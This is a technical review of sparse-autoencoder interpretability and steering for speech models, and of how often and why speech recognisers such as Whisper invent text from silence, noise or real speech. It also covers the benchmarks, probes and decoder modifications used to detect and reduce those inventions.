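Even with better captioning models, audio features remain hard to label automatically. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) studies CosyVoice3, a speech generator whose language model handles both text tokens and speech tokens. Gemini 3.0 Pro labelled some features from text and others from one-second clips, then rated how well new examples fitted each label. The score is how often a true example was rated above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Text features scored 0.921 and audio features 0.653. Because Gemini both wrote and checked the labels, human listeners would be needed to tell whether a low score means that the feature has no clear meaning or that Gemini misheard the clips.

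### Do the same features come back?

If features reflect the speech model itself, a second autoencoder with different random starting weights should find roughly the same ones. Aparin and colleagues compared features by when they fire. For each pair of features, they divided the number of frames where both fire by the number where at least one does, and counted the pair as a match if the result was above 0.5.

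Their abstract reports that over 50% of features recur across random seeds, but the detailed results are less uniform. The table shows how many of HuBERT's 6,144 features recurred with a second seed for each of three kinds of audio, and how many had a match in Whisper on speech.

| HuBERT layer | Second seed, speech | Second seed, other sounds | Second seed, music | Match in Whisper, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
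| 1 | 419 (7%) | 447 (7%) | 363 (6%) | 50 (1%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 1,395 (23%) | 1,517 (25%) | 95 (2%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,537 (41%) | 65 (1%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 2,725 (44%) | 3,390 (55%) | 125 (2%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 1,826 (30%) | 2,267 (37%) | 180 (3%) |

Only three of the fifteen seed comparisons exceed 50%, all in layers 10 and 12. Features that never fire in the sample cannot match anything, which may partly explain the low matching rates. Still, a feature found in HuBERT's first layer will probably be missing from an autoencoder trained with a different seed.

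The paper's steering experiments use Whisper, but it reports no comparison of Whisper autoencoders trained from different seeds. It compares the finished autoencoder only with a copy saved halfway through the same training run, and 4,650 features matched at layer 12. This test is much easier to pass. In HuBERT's first layer, 1,532 features matched the halfway copy, but only 419 matched the autoencoder trained from a second seed.

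Hardly any HuBERT features have a counterpart in Whisper. The two models were trained on different data with different objectives, so they may well divide up sound differently. But the matching rule is also strict about timing. If a feature fires for five frames in one model and its counterpart fires for five frames starting two frames later, their overlap is three frames out of seven, or 0.43, which is too low to count as a match. A test that allowed small shifts would show how much of the mismatch comes from timing.

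Features in text models are unstable too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% recurred. They compared the features' directions, not when they fire, so these percentages do not show whether speech features are more or less stable than text features. They also found that autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active, as AudioSAE's do on average, were less stable than those trained with a penalty on total feature strength.

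### Why erasing one vowel takes a thousand features

Aparin and colleagues tested whether features separate one speech sound from another by trying to erase the letter "A" from HuBERT's last layer. They used recordings of five people saying English letters and ranked the features by how well each distinguished "A" from the other vowels. Then they removed features in that order, retraining a classifier after each removal. "A" almost disappeared after they had removed 1,152 features, 19% of the total, while the other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% were gone. Erasing accents required removing about 2,000 features.

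Aparin and colleagues contrast this with text models, where they say tens of features are enough to remove gender or occupation. They cite *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), which is about removing knowledge of hazardous biology, not gender or occupation. Changing 10 to 20 features made a text model fail many questions on that subject. Setting the features to zero had little effect, so Farrell and colleagues forced them to negative values.

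In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) took a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses partly by gender, and removed up to 50 features to make it rely on profession instead. They did not retrain the classifier afterwards, so it could not switch to any cues that remained. The speech test allows retraining and is therefore much harder to pass, which partly explains the gap between tens of features and a thousand.

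The count also depends heavily on the classifier. With standard regularisation, which penalises large weights, erasing a vowel took only 160 to 400 features. Aparin and colleagues prefer the unregularised figure because a classifier without that penalty can use every remaining trace of the vowel. However, they had more features than training recordings, and they acknowledge that the unregularised classifier was numerically unstable. Neither figure is a firm measurement of how widely a vowel is spread across HuBERT's features.

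Even so, hundreds of features is a lot for one vowel. Aparin and colleagues attribute the number to redundancy and to speech information being distributed. This is plausible for accent, which affects vowels, consonants, rhythm and intonation, but less convincing for a single vowel. In the reverse experiment, on HuBERT's layer 9, one or two well-chosen features were enough to recognise a vowel. So the dictionary contains a few very good vowel features and hundreds of others that hold enough of the same information for a new classifier to use.

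Alternatively, HuBERT may store the vowel compactly and the autoencoder may split it up. HuBERT-base's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so the 1,152 features cannot all correspond to independent parts of a vector. Choi and colleagues' arithmetic with speech sounds, which held for all 19 phonological properties they tested, also suggests compact storage.

Splitting could happen with vowels, for example, which phoneticians chart mainly by the tongue's height and how far back it is. An autoencoder could describe this chart with two features, one for each axis, or with dozens that each respond to a small region. In the second case, a retrained classifier can still identify "A" from neighbouring features after the feature at its centre is deleted.

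*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a concept must split when the reconstruction has to be accurate and fewer features can be active at once than the concept has dimensions. With 50 active features per frame, the proof does not imply that a two-dimensional vowel chart must split. It may apply to accent, or to a frame as a whole, since the same 50 features must also describe the speaker, the room and the neighbouring sounds.

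Results on text also support the splitting explanation. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. The features that rarely recurred across runs still occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, as if each autoencoder had divided that region differently. Removing these features affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Nobody has yet repeated this analysis on speech.

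Splitting and the strict test together probably explain much of the thousand-feature figure for vowels, while accent may really be spread out. Researchers could check this directly, without the autoencoder, by deleting directions from HuBERT's own vectors one at a time, retraining the classifier after each deletion, and counting how many deletions it takes to erase "A". If ten were enough, the autoencoder would be responsible for most of the thousand-feature count.

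### Sparse features in an audio language model

In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to activations from layers 5, 16 and 26 of Qwen2-Audio's text model, not its audio encoder. Their features therefore represent sound after the text model has begun to process it.

To choose clips that represent a feature, they multiplied its average strength over a clip's $T$ tokens by the share of tokens where it is active:

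$$r = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t\right)\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[z_t > 0]\right)$$

Suppose a feature has strength 10 on five of 100 tokens in one clip and strength 1 on 50 of 100 tokens in another. The average is 0.5 in both, but the first clip scores 0.025 and the second 0.25. The rule therefore favours sustained sounds such as sirens over brief ones such as single consonants.

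Faisal and colleagues kept the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike, captioned four clips for each, and had a text model summarise the captions. On a collection of everyday sounds, the resulting names matched the reference labels with an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.08 for the model's raw dimensions. Experts listened to clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names based on raw dimensions. The results are good for sounds that a caption can describe, but they do not show that the method can name phonemes, which AudioSAE's captions failed to do.

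Faisal and colleagues also steered the model by setting chosen features to a fixed value. This changed the reported emotion from neutral to happy in 75% of cases and from happy to angry in 47%, compared with 13% and 4% when they changed raw dimensions instead. They measured only how often the answer moved to the target. A steered model that called every recording happy would do well on this test, so it would help to know whether the model still answered other questions about the same recordings correctly.

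### Two ways to steer

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, define the two main kinds of steering, which they use against hallucinated text. One adds a difference of mean activations. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a set of recordings on which the model behaves as wanted, and $\mathcal{B}$ a set on which it does not. For each recording $i$, $\mathbf{h}^{(i)}$ is the activation at the chosen layer, averaged over all frames:

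$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{h}^{(i)} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbf{h}^{(i)}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t = \mathbf{h}_t + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves every frame $t$ towards the wanted behaviour, and a larger $\alpha$ moves it further. Choi and colleagues built their voicing direction in the same way. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ contains every average difference between the two sets, so if the recordings in $\mathcal{A}$ are also louder, for example, steering will shift whatever represents loudness too.

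The other kind changes only selected sparse features:

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \alpha\,\mathbf{s} \odot \bar{\mathbf{z}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $\mathbf{s}$ are 1 for features to strengthen, −1 for features to weaken and 0 for the rest. The choice of features and their signs comes from a classifier trained to predict the unwanted behaviour. The vector $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ holds each feature's average strength, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, so features that are usually weak change little. The rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{h}}'$ then replaces the original.

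The two methods are closer than they look. Substituting $\mathbf{z}'$ into the second equation gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}' = \hat{\mathbf{h}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{s} \odot \bar{\mathbf{z}})$$

The last term is the same for every frame, so this method too adds a fixed vector, built from selected features instead of a difference of means. It also replaces $\mathbf{h}$ with its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, which can change the output even when $\alpha$ is zero. A fair comparison of the two methods should therefore include a run with the autoencoder in place and no steering.

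In a multiplicative variant, $\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} \odot \alpha^{\mathbf{s}}$, the change depends on the frame. With $\alpha = 2$, it doubles the features chosen for strengthening and halves those chosen for weakening, but leaves features at zero unchanged. It can therefore weaken a sound the model has detected but cannot introduce a new one.

Koriagin and colleagues applied the additive formula to single features of CosyVoice3, using 40 voices and ten texts. Strengthening a laughter feature raised the probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791, as judged by a separate classifier. Steering another feature changed the speaking rate, lengthening the voiced part of the speech from an average of 3.96 seconds to 10.57 in one direction and shortening it to 2.75 in the other. The labels for these features came from the same automatic procedure that scored only 0.653 on audio, so individual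 features can have a clear and controllable effect even when the average score is weak.

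## How often and why speech recognisers hallucinate text

Aparin and colleagues developed their steering methods because Whisper produces fluent sentences from recordings in which nobody speaks. Recognisers also add invented sentences to transcripts of real speech, and sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. In a mishearing, by contrast, the wrong words still sound like the right ones. Readers can easily correct "orchestra violence" to "orchestra violins", an example from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), but they have no such clue when a sentence is invented.

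*Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) uses meaning to separate loops from hallucinations. A loop mostly repeats what the speaker said, so the transcript stays close in meaning to the correct one, whereas hallucinated text bears little relation to the speech. Hallucination is harder to separate from mishearing. When Whisper writes "white rice" for "white lice", the words sound alike, but the word probabilities the model learned in training also contribute to the error. *MondegreensEval* tests such cases separately from hallucination, using 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly identical.

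Word error rate hides rare hallucinations because it averages errors over all words. If recordings average 14 words and a recogniser adds a 15-word sentence to one in seventy of them, its word error rate rises by only about 1.5 percentage points. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that for recordings without speech, researchers instead count how many produce any text, since all of it is wrong.

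### Careless Whisper

In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service twice. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Hallucinations tended to change between runs, so the researchers hand-checked recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first run added a sentence about a mixing bowl and the second added one about egg wash.

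Confirmed hallucinations appeared in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Some of these recordings produced a hallucination in only one of the two runs, so the share of transcripts was 312 of 26,280, or 1.2%. Both figures are probably too low, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Some fell into more than one category:

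- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. In one, a story about a boy taking an umbrella turned into a killing.
- 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions.
- 8% imitated a video presenter, thanked viewers or gave a website address.

Hallucinations appeared in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers. The gap remained when the researchers matched speakers by age, education and other traits (1.8% and 1.1%). They attribute the gap to pauses, which took up 41% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia and 15% of the others.

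The study's regression gives this explanation only weak support. Its coefficients imply that the extra pauses raise the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. But speakers with aphasia also said fewer words per recording (12 on average, against 16), which lowers the odds by about 20%. These effects nearly cancel, leaving most of the gap to the coefficient for aphasia, which is not significant at the 5% level.

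The comparison with other recognisers is weaker still, because Koenecke and colleagues used the 187 recordings they had selected for Whisper's failures. They found no comparable hallucinations from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or RevAI on these recordings, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But other systems might fail on different recordings, which this test would miss. When they tested Whisper again in December 2023, after an update, it failed on only 12 of the 187.

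### Inventions in real speech since then

Later work shows that other developers' models hallucinate too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on 57,390 segments of company earnings calls. They selected segments on which the models disagreed most and paid annotators to mark any text with no phonetic match in the audio. The final dataset has 3,611 clips.

| Model | Clips with hallucinated text | Clips with loops | Minimum share of all segments with either error |
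|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 29.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Nvidia Canary-1B | 33.6% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Nvidia Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Nvidia Parakeet | 33.7% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The middle columns overstate everyday rates because the clips are unusually hard. The last column gives minimum rates because it divides each model's faulty clips by all 57,390 segments, as if the unannotated ones contained no errors. These minimums are close to the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper*, but HALAS also counts single invented words such as "you" and "okay". On average, ten phrases made up 55% of a model's hallucinations.

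GPT-4o mini, a text model, rated more than a quarter of the hallucinations from Whisper large-v3 as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed the original meaning. The share was above 38% for Whisper large-v2 and both Canary models. GPT-4o mini usually gave the same rating when asked again, but this consistency doesn't show that its ratings were accurate.

### Text from silence, music and noise

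In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. The model produced text for 40.3% of them, and 9.1% of those outputs contained loops of repeated text. Two phrases, "thank you" (24.8%) and "thanks for watching" (10.3%), made up over a third of the hallucinations, and ten phrases made up over half. Others included "oh my god", "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" and a subtitle credit to the Amara.org community, and a few outputs were obscene threats.

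Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, compared three versions of Whisper. The table shows how often each wrote words.

| Recordings | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone (42) | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music (600) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds (1,168) | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

All three versions produced at least a full stop for every recording, so counting any output as a hallucination would give a rate of 100%. Zolkepli's rates are higher than 40.3% partly because the sounds and settings differ. For example, the earlier study left out music and set Whisper's language to English.

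These tests do not cover the newer models, including gpt-transcribe, that OpenAI now offers alongside whisper-1 (OpenAI's *Create transcription*). Whisper large-v3 is still popular, with about 4.6 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Other current recognisers also output text when given noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, tested several on a selected set of noise recordings and reports hallucination rates of 25.2% for Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, 29.3% for FunASR and 35.5% for a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio. Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder was trained on machine-generated transcripts, which may include some text that Qwen3-ASR hallucinated.

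Developers often filter out hallucinated transcripts before training a new model on another model's output. Zolkepli argues that this does not stop the new model from hallucinating, because it is never trained on noisy recordings whose correct transcript is empty.

Speech benchmarks miss this failure for a similar reason. Zolkepli searched several collections for two obvious signs: a token repeated six or more times in a row, and words where a speech detector found no voice. They appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of everyday sounds from YouTube, but in only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, whose developers had cut podcasts and YouTube videos down to the speech. The search can't detect sentences invented during speech, so the low figure for GigaSpeech doesn't rule them out.

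### Benchmarks that separate hallucination from other errors

Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, present SHALLOW, which gives each transcript four scores, for invented words, similar-sounding words, grammar and meaning. The score for invented words is usually

$$\mathrm{LF} = 0.5\,r_i + 0.3\,r_s + 0.2\,r_d$$

where $r_i$, $r_s$ and $r_d$ are the shares of added, replaced and missing words. The meaning score uses text models to compare short phrases and whole sentences, and penalises contradictions.

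The meaning score catches errors that word error rate underestimates. Phi-4-Multimodal, an audio language model, transcribed "I can not rotate my neck" as "I can rotate my neck". The word error rate was 16%, but the meaning score was 60.8 out of 100, where higher is worse. Splitting "lightheaded" into two words gave a word error rate of 67% but a meaning score of only 8.5.

But SHALLOW measures damage to the transcript more than hallucination. It counts the loss of the word "not", which is a serious error but not an invention. Its score for invented words can also be higher for a harmless paraphrase than for an invention. Transcribing "They joined us for dinner" as "They came over to eat with us" scores 0.38, while adding "with magical stones" to "They are playing chess outside" scores 0.19.

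*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPT-4o mini to compare each transcript with the correct one and decide whether it contained a hallucination. The table gives the word error rate, followed by the share of recordings whose transcripts contained one.

| Model | LibriSpeech audiobooks | US Supreme Court | Medical dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
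| Whisper large-v3 | 2.2% / 0.3% | 18.8% / 15.4% | 19.2% / 4.5% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 3.3% / 0.1% | 18.5% / 13.8% | 20.0% / 6.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.0% / 0.7% | 35.3% / 37.1% | 25.5% / 22.8% |
| HuBERT, fine-tuned | 2.2% / 0.1% | 30.2% / 20.4% | 32.2% / 12.0% |

Qwen2-Audio appears to perform as well as Whisper large-v3 on audiobooks, but it hallucinated five times as often on medical dialogues. The exact rates are less reliable, because GPT-4o mini's labels matched a human annotator's on 60% of a set of very poor transcripts, while two humans agreed on 71%. GPT-4o mini also labelled all of HuBERT's transcripts of deliberately corrupted speech as hallucinations. HuBERT has no decoder to produce fluent sentences, so many of those transcripts were probably garbled rather than hallucinated.

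HALAS lets researchers check automatic measures against human labels. The best measures, character error rate and a meaning score, reached about 0.81 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hallucinations appeared in transcripts with word error rates as low as 6.25%.

A useful benchmark must also check that the model still transcribes real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of turbo whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data. This model wrote words for 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, the lowest rate of any model tested, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the original turbo.

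### Subtitles and the decoder

The recurring phrases are the best evidence that Whisper learned to hallucinate from web subtitles. One is "subtitles by the Amara.org community", the kind of credit that often appears on screen while music plays and no one speaks. Radford and colleagues paired each 30-second segment of training audio with the text shown during that time, and found many misaligned transcripts. They removed the worst sources, but any remaining mismatches would have taught Whisper to write text where there is no speech. The phrases also vary by language, as subtitles do. For example, Zolkepli lists the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". This evidence is indirect, because researchers outside OpenAI can't search the training data.

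Subtitles explain which phrases appear, but not why Whisper produces any text for noise. The usual explanation is that the decoder, as a language model, produces likely text when the sound gives it little evidence. One result from the 2025 study of non-speech audio supports this. When the researchers cut or extended 200 recordings to different lengths, at most 31% of the hallucinations matched Whisper's text for the original recording, so the kind of sound does not determine the words.

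Second, they varied the beam size, the number of candidate transcripts that Whisper keeps while searching for the most probable one. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased the share of recordings with detected hallucinations from 19.5% to 28.2%, among recordings that combined speech with other sounds. The reported breakdown implies that loops stayed at about 15% of recordings, while stock phrases rose from about 5% to 15%. One would expect this rise if the decoder assigns stock phrases high probability, because a larger beam searches more thoroughly for probable transcripts.

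A smaller decoder does not prevent hallucination. Turbo has four decoder layers instead of large-v3's 32, but still wrote words for 96.7% of the music recordings. It was also more prone to loops than large-v3. Zolkepli made 1,440 clips in which a sound or phrase repeats a known number of times. In its worst 5% of clips, turbo wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as there were, whereas large-v3 usually wrote the right number even in clips close to its own worst 5%.

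*Calm-Whisper* (2025) greatly reduced hallucinations over noise by changing attention heads in the decoder. Aparin and colleagues also greatly reduced them by steering the encoder, so the encoder affects hallucination as well.

### Pauses and 30-second windows

A 2025 experiment gives stronger evidence about pauses than the comparison of speakers in *Careless Whisper*. It used 80 sentences of about ten seconds each that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and added other sounds before them, after them or both. With one second of added sound, 0.3% of transcripts contained a loop or a known stock phrase. The share rose to 11.9% with ten seconds, 27.8% with twenty and 44.5% with thirty. Silence of various lengths had a similar effect (17.1%, compared with 21.1% for other sounds).

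Longer pauses also push a recording past 30 seconds, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of pauses from the effect of splitting the recording into Whisper's 30-second windows. For example, if 30 seconds of noise precede a sentence, the first window contains no speech.

Errors can also spread from one window to the next. Whisper uses the timestamps it predicts to decide where the next window starts, and it may receive the previous window's text as context. Radford and colleagues found that adding this context lowered the average word error rate over seven datasets from 10.2% to 10.0%, but raised the rate on one of them from 4.6% to 6.2%. Mistakes carried over from earlier windows could explain the increase, though they did not test this.

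Removing non-speech sections before transcription prevents most of these hallucinations. Using a separate speech detector called Silero reduced the share of transcripts with a detected hallucination from 21.3% to 0.2%, and the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. *WhisperX* (2023) likewise cuts long recordings where speech starts and stops. Neither method can prevent hallucinations while someone is talking.

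### Why Whisper's filter misses confident inventions

Whisper has its own filter for windows without speech. It discards the text only if

$$p_{\text{no speech}} > 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t < -1$$

The first number is the probability that Whisper assigns to its special token for "no speech". The second is the average log-probability of the $n$ tokens it generated. An average of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. Text with an average above −1 stays in the transcript even if the no-speech probability is 99%.

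Stock phrases pass easily because their later words are predictable. Suppose Whisper writes six tokens, giving the first a probability of only 0.05 and each of the others 0.9. The average is

$$\frac{\log 0.05 + 5\log 0.9}{6} \approx -0.59$$

so the filter keeps the phrase, although Whisper considered its first word very unlikely. Text also passes whenever the no-speech probability is 0.6 or lower, however unsure Whisper is of the words.

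Aparin and colleagues applied this rule to 26,963 test clips of mostly non-speech sound. 86.8% of the clips passed for Whisper large-v3 and 72.6% for Whisper-small. The voices or music in some clips do not explain the result. In one collection, removing clips with such labels lowered the rate for large-v3 only from 75.0% to 73.6%. A clip that passes may still produce only punctuation, so these figures do not measure how often the models invent words.

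Radford and colleagues require both conditions because the no-speech probability was not reliable enough alone. Whisper has a separate check for loops: if the text compresses by a factor of more than 2.4, as repetitive text does, Whisper transcribes the audio again with more randomness. Zolkepli reports that vLLM, which companies use to run models at scale, does not offer these thresholds, so some products may run Whisper without them.

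### Medicine, courts and captions

An AI transcription tool used in hospitals invents things nobody said, according to an Associated Press report linked in *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, 2025), a summary of the 2024 study. Healthcare Brew (2024) warns that such errors could misrepresent patients with speech difficulties and make their assessment records inaccurate. A single wrong word can also change the medical meaning of a sentence. In the SHALLOW tests, one speaker described a sensation of the room spinning, but Phi-4-Multimodal wrote "empty" in place of "spinning", which removes a sign of vertigo.

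These findings establish a risk to patients but do not measure harm. The 2024 study used research interviews, and the tests on medical dialogues compared transcripts without following anyone's treatment. AI medical scribes use a second model to turn the transcript of a consultation into a clinical note. That model may drop an invented sentence or rewrite it as a plausible clinical finding, so error rates for transcripts do not directly predict errors in notes.

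Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 15.4% of the Supreme Court recordings, as counted by GPT-4o mini, but these were test transcripts, not official records. Koenecke and colleagues warn that an invented threat in the transcript of a trial or prison call could count against a defendant. They also argue that US disability law may prohibit employers from screening job interviews with a recogniser that works worse for people with speech impairments. They present these as possible consequences and report no actual case of either.

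Invented captions are more dangerous for deaf viewers, who cannot check them against the sound. A hearing viewer will probably notice "thanks for watching" over a silent scene, but a deaf viewer may mistake a more plausible invention for something a speaker really said. Staff at a clinic or court that deletes its recordings after transcription cannot check the text against the audio either.

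## Detecting and suppressing hallucinated text from inside the model

Whisper's built-in filter uses only the probabilities of output tokens, so it misses hallucinated text that the model gives a high probability. Researchers have therefore looked for better signs of hallucination in the model's activations. They have also tried to prevent hallucinations by changing those activations or the weights that produce them.

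### What probes can detect

Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on the decoder's activation at the end-of-text token, when the transcript is complete. They ran Whisper large-v3 on the clean LibriSpeech test set and picked 150 transcripts without errors and the 200 with the highest word error rates. The best probe, at layer 22, distinguished the two groups with 93.4% accuracy. Accuracy on Common Voice was 88.1%. Probes on Qwen2-Audio reached 70.2% on LibriSpeech and 83.6% on Common Voice.

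Glazer and colleagues call this hallucination prediction, but most of the bad transcripts probably contained ordinary errors. Atwany and colleagues found hallucinations in only 0.3% of Whisper large-v3's LibriSpeech transcripts. At that rate, the 2,620 recordings in the clean test set would yield about eight hallucinated transcripts, not 200. The experiment also leaves out all transcripts of middling quality, which a monitor in daily use would have to classify. The paper gives the size of its small sample as 400, although the two groups of 150 and 200 add up to 350. The accuracies for individual layers suggest a test set of about 90 recordings, so chance alone could move the result by about five points either way.

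*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using real speech in which people had marked the hallucinations. Probes on Whisper large-v3's decoder detected hallucinations better than classifiers built on text metrics and detectors built on language models, without needing a correct transcript for comparison. Combining the probes with the text metrics worked best.

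Glazer and colleagues also trained probes to tell speech from other sounds, using 400 recordings of each. For the non-speech recordings, they focused on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. Probes on decoder layers 10 to 28 made no mistakes, so Whisper's activations seem to encode the absence of speech even while it outputs a sentence.

However, these probes also read the final token, whose activation reflects the text as well as the sound. Speakers in audiobooks rarely say "thanks for watching", so a probe could score well by detecting Whisper's stock phrases. A fairer test would include recordings in which someone actually says them. Zolkepli has synthesised 29,112 such clips in 83 languages.

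Predicting which non-speech clips will trigger text is much harder. Aparin and colleagues tried this using the encoder's activations, averaged over each clip. They measured AUC, the chance that a clip which triggers text scores higher than one which doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averaged 0.76 across the encoder's layers for Whisper-small and 0.77 for large-v3. Sparse features gave 0.74 and 0.80. The last layers gave the best predictions. The cues also vary between collections of sounds. For Whisper-small, a classifier trained on one set of noises scored 0.46 on another, slightly worse than guessing.

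The gap between 100% accuracy and an AUC of 0.77 reflects different tasks. A speech detector can use any difference between voices and other sounds, but those differences help little when hardly any clip contains speech. The encoder classifier must also predict before the decoder has produced any text, whereas the quality probe uses the finished transcript.

A quality probe can flag a transcript for review, and a speech detector can blank the text over noise. Once a system has detected that a clip has no speech, it can discard any output, so it doesn't need to predict whether Whisper will write something. Aparin and colleagues wanted that prediction so they could find features to steer.

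### Repetition loops and one attention head

Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings on which Whisper tends to get stuck in a loop. In each of the 32 decoder layers, they patched or ablated the cross-attention, the self-attention (which reads the text written so far) or the feed-forward block. For patching, they used a clean recording that caused no loop as the reference.

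Patching the cross-attention in layer 23 fixed 76% of the cases, and layer 18 fixed another 13%. Changes to self-attention and feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect. Cross-attention head 13 in layer 18 alone suppressed repetition by 78.1%. Since 78.1% of 102 recordings isn't a whole number, the figure may measure the amount of repeated text or come from a subset.

The decoder can access the sound only through cross-attention, so it plausibly repeats words because it loses track of its position in the recording. Glazer and colleagues measured the size of the attention outputs during one loop. In layer 18, the cross-attention output started high but then declined, while the self-attention output stayed high. They suggest that failing cross-attention triggers the loop and self-attention sustains it, though a single trace is weak evidence for this.

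The fault may not be in head 13, even though intervening there succeeded. Intervening on layer 18 fixed only 13% of the cases that intervening on layer 23 had missed, so the two interventions mostly work on the same recordings. A loop may depend on several components, in which case disrupting any one of them would end it. But not every disturbance ends a loop, since the self-attention patches failed.

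As in the "white rice" experiment, the test set contains only failures, so it can't show how often the patch would damage a normal transcript. The paper also doesn't report whether the text that replaced the loops was correct. The researchers picked the best of 640 cross-attention heads using the same recordings they used to evaluate it, which tends to inflate the result.

### Calm-Whisper

*Calm-Whisper* modifies the decoder's self-attention to reduce the text that Whisper produces from noise. The paper tests the unmodified Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of city noise lasting up to four seconds, and counts any output as a hallucination. By that measure, the model hallucinated on 99.97% of the clips, and more than half of the outputs were just "so".

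They then looked for the heads responsible. Each decoder layer has 20 self-attention heads, numbered 0 to 19, and each test switched off the head with a given number in every layer at once. Heads 1, 6 and 11 had the largest effects. The error rates in the table are for the clean and the harder LibriSpeech test sets.

| Change to Whisper large-v3 | City noise clips with text | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, harder |
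|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1 and 11 off | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 off | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 fine-tuned | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder fine-tuned | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

The paper attributes over 75% of the hallucinations to "3 of the 20 heads", but each head number refers to one head in each of the 32 layers, so the three numbers cover 96 heads, or 15% of the decoder's self-attention heads. The numbering is arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer has no special connection to head 1 in the next. Testing heads individually might identify a much smaller group. The effects also don't simply add up, since switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than switching off head 1 alone.

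Since switching heads off harmed transcription, the researchers fine-tuned them instead. They froze the rest of the model and trained the heads on 105 hours of noise and music with blank transcripts. After five passes through the data, the hallucination rate was 15.51%, and errors on LibriSpeech had barely increased. The number of outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. When they trained the whole decoder in the same way for three passes, the model stopped producing text for noise but could no longer transcribe speech.

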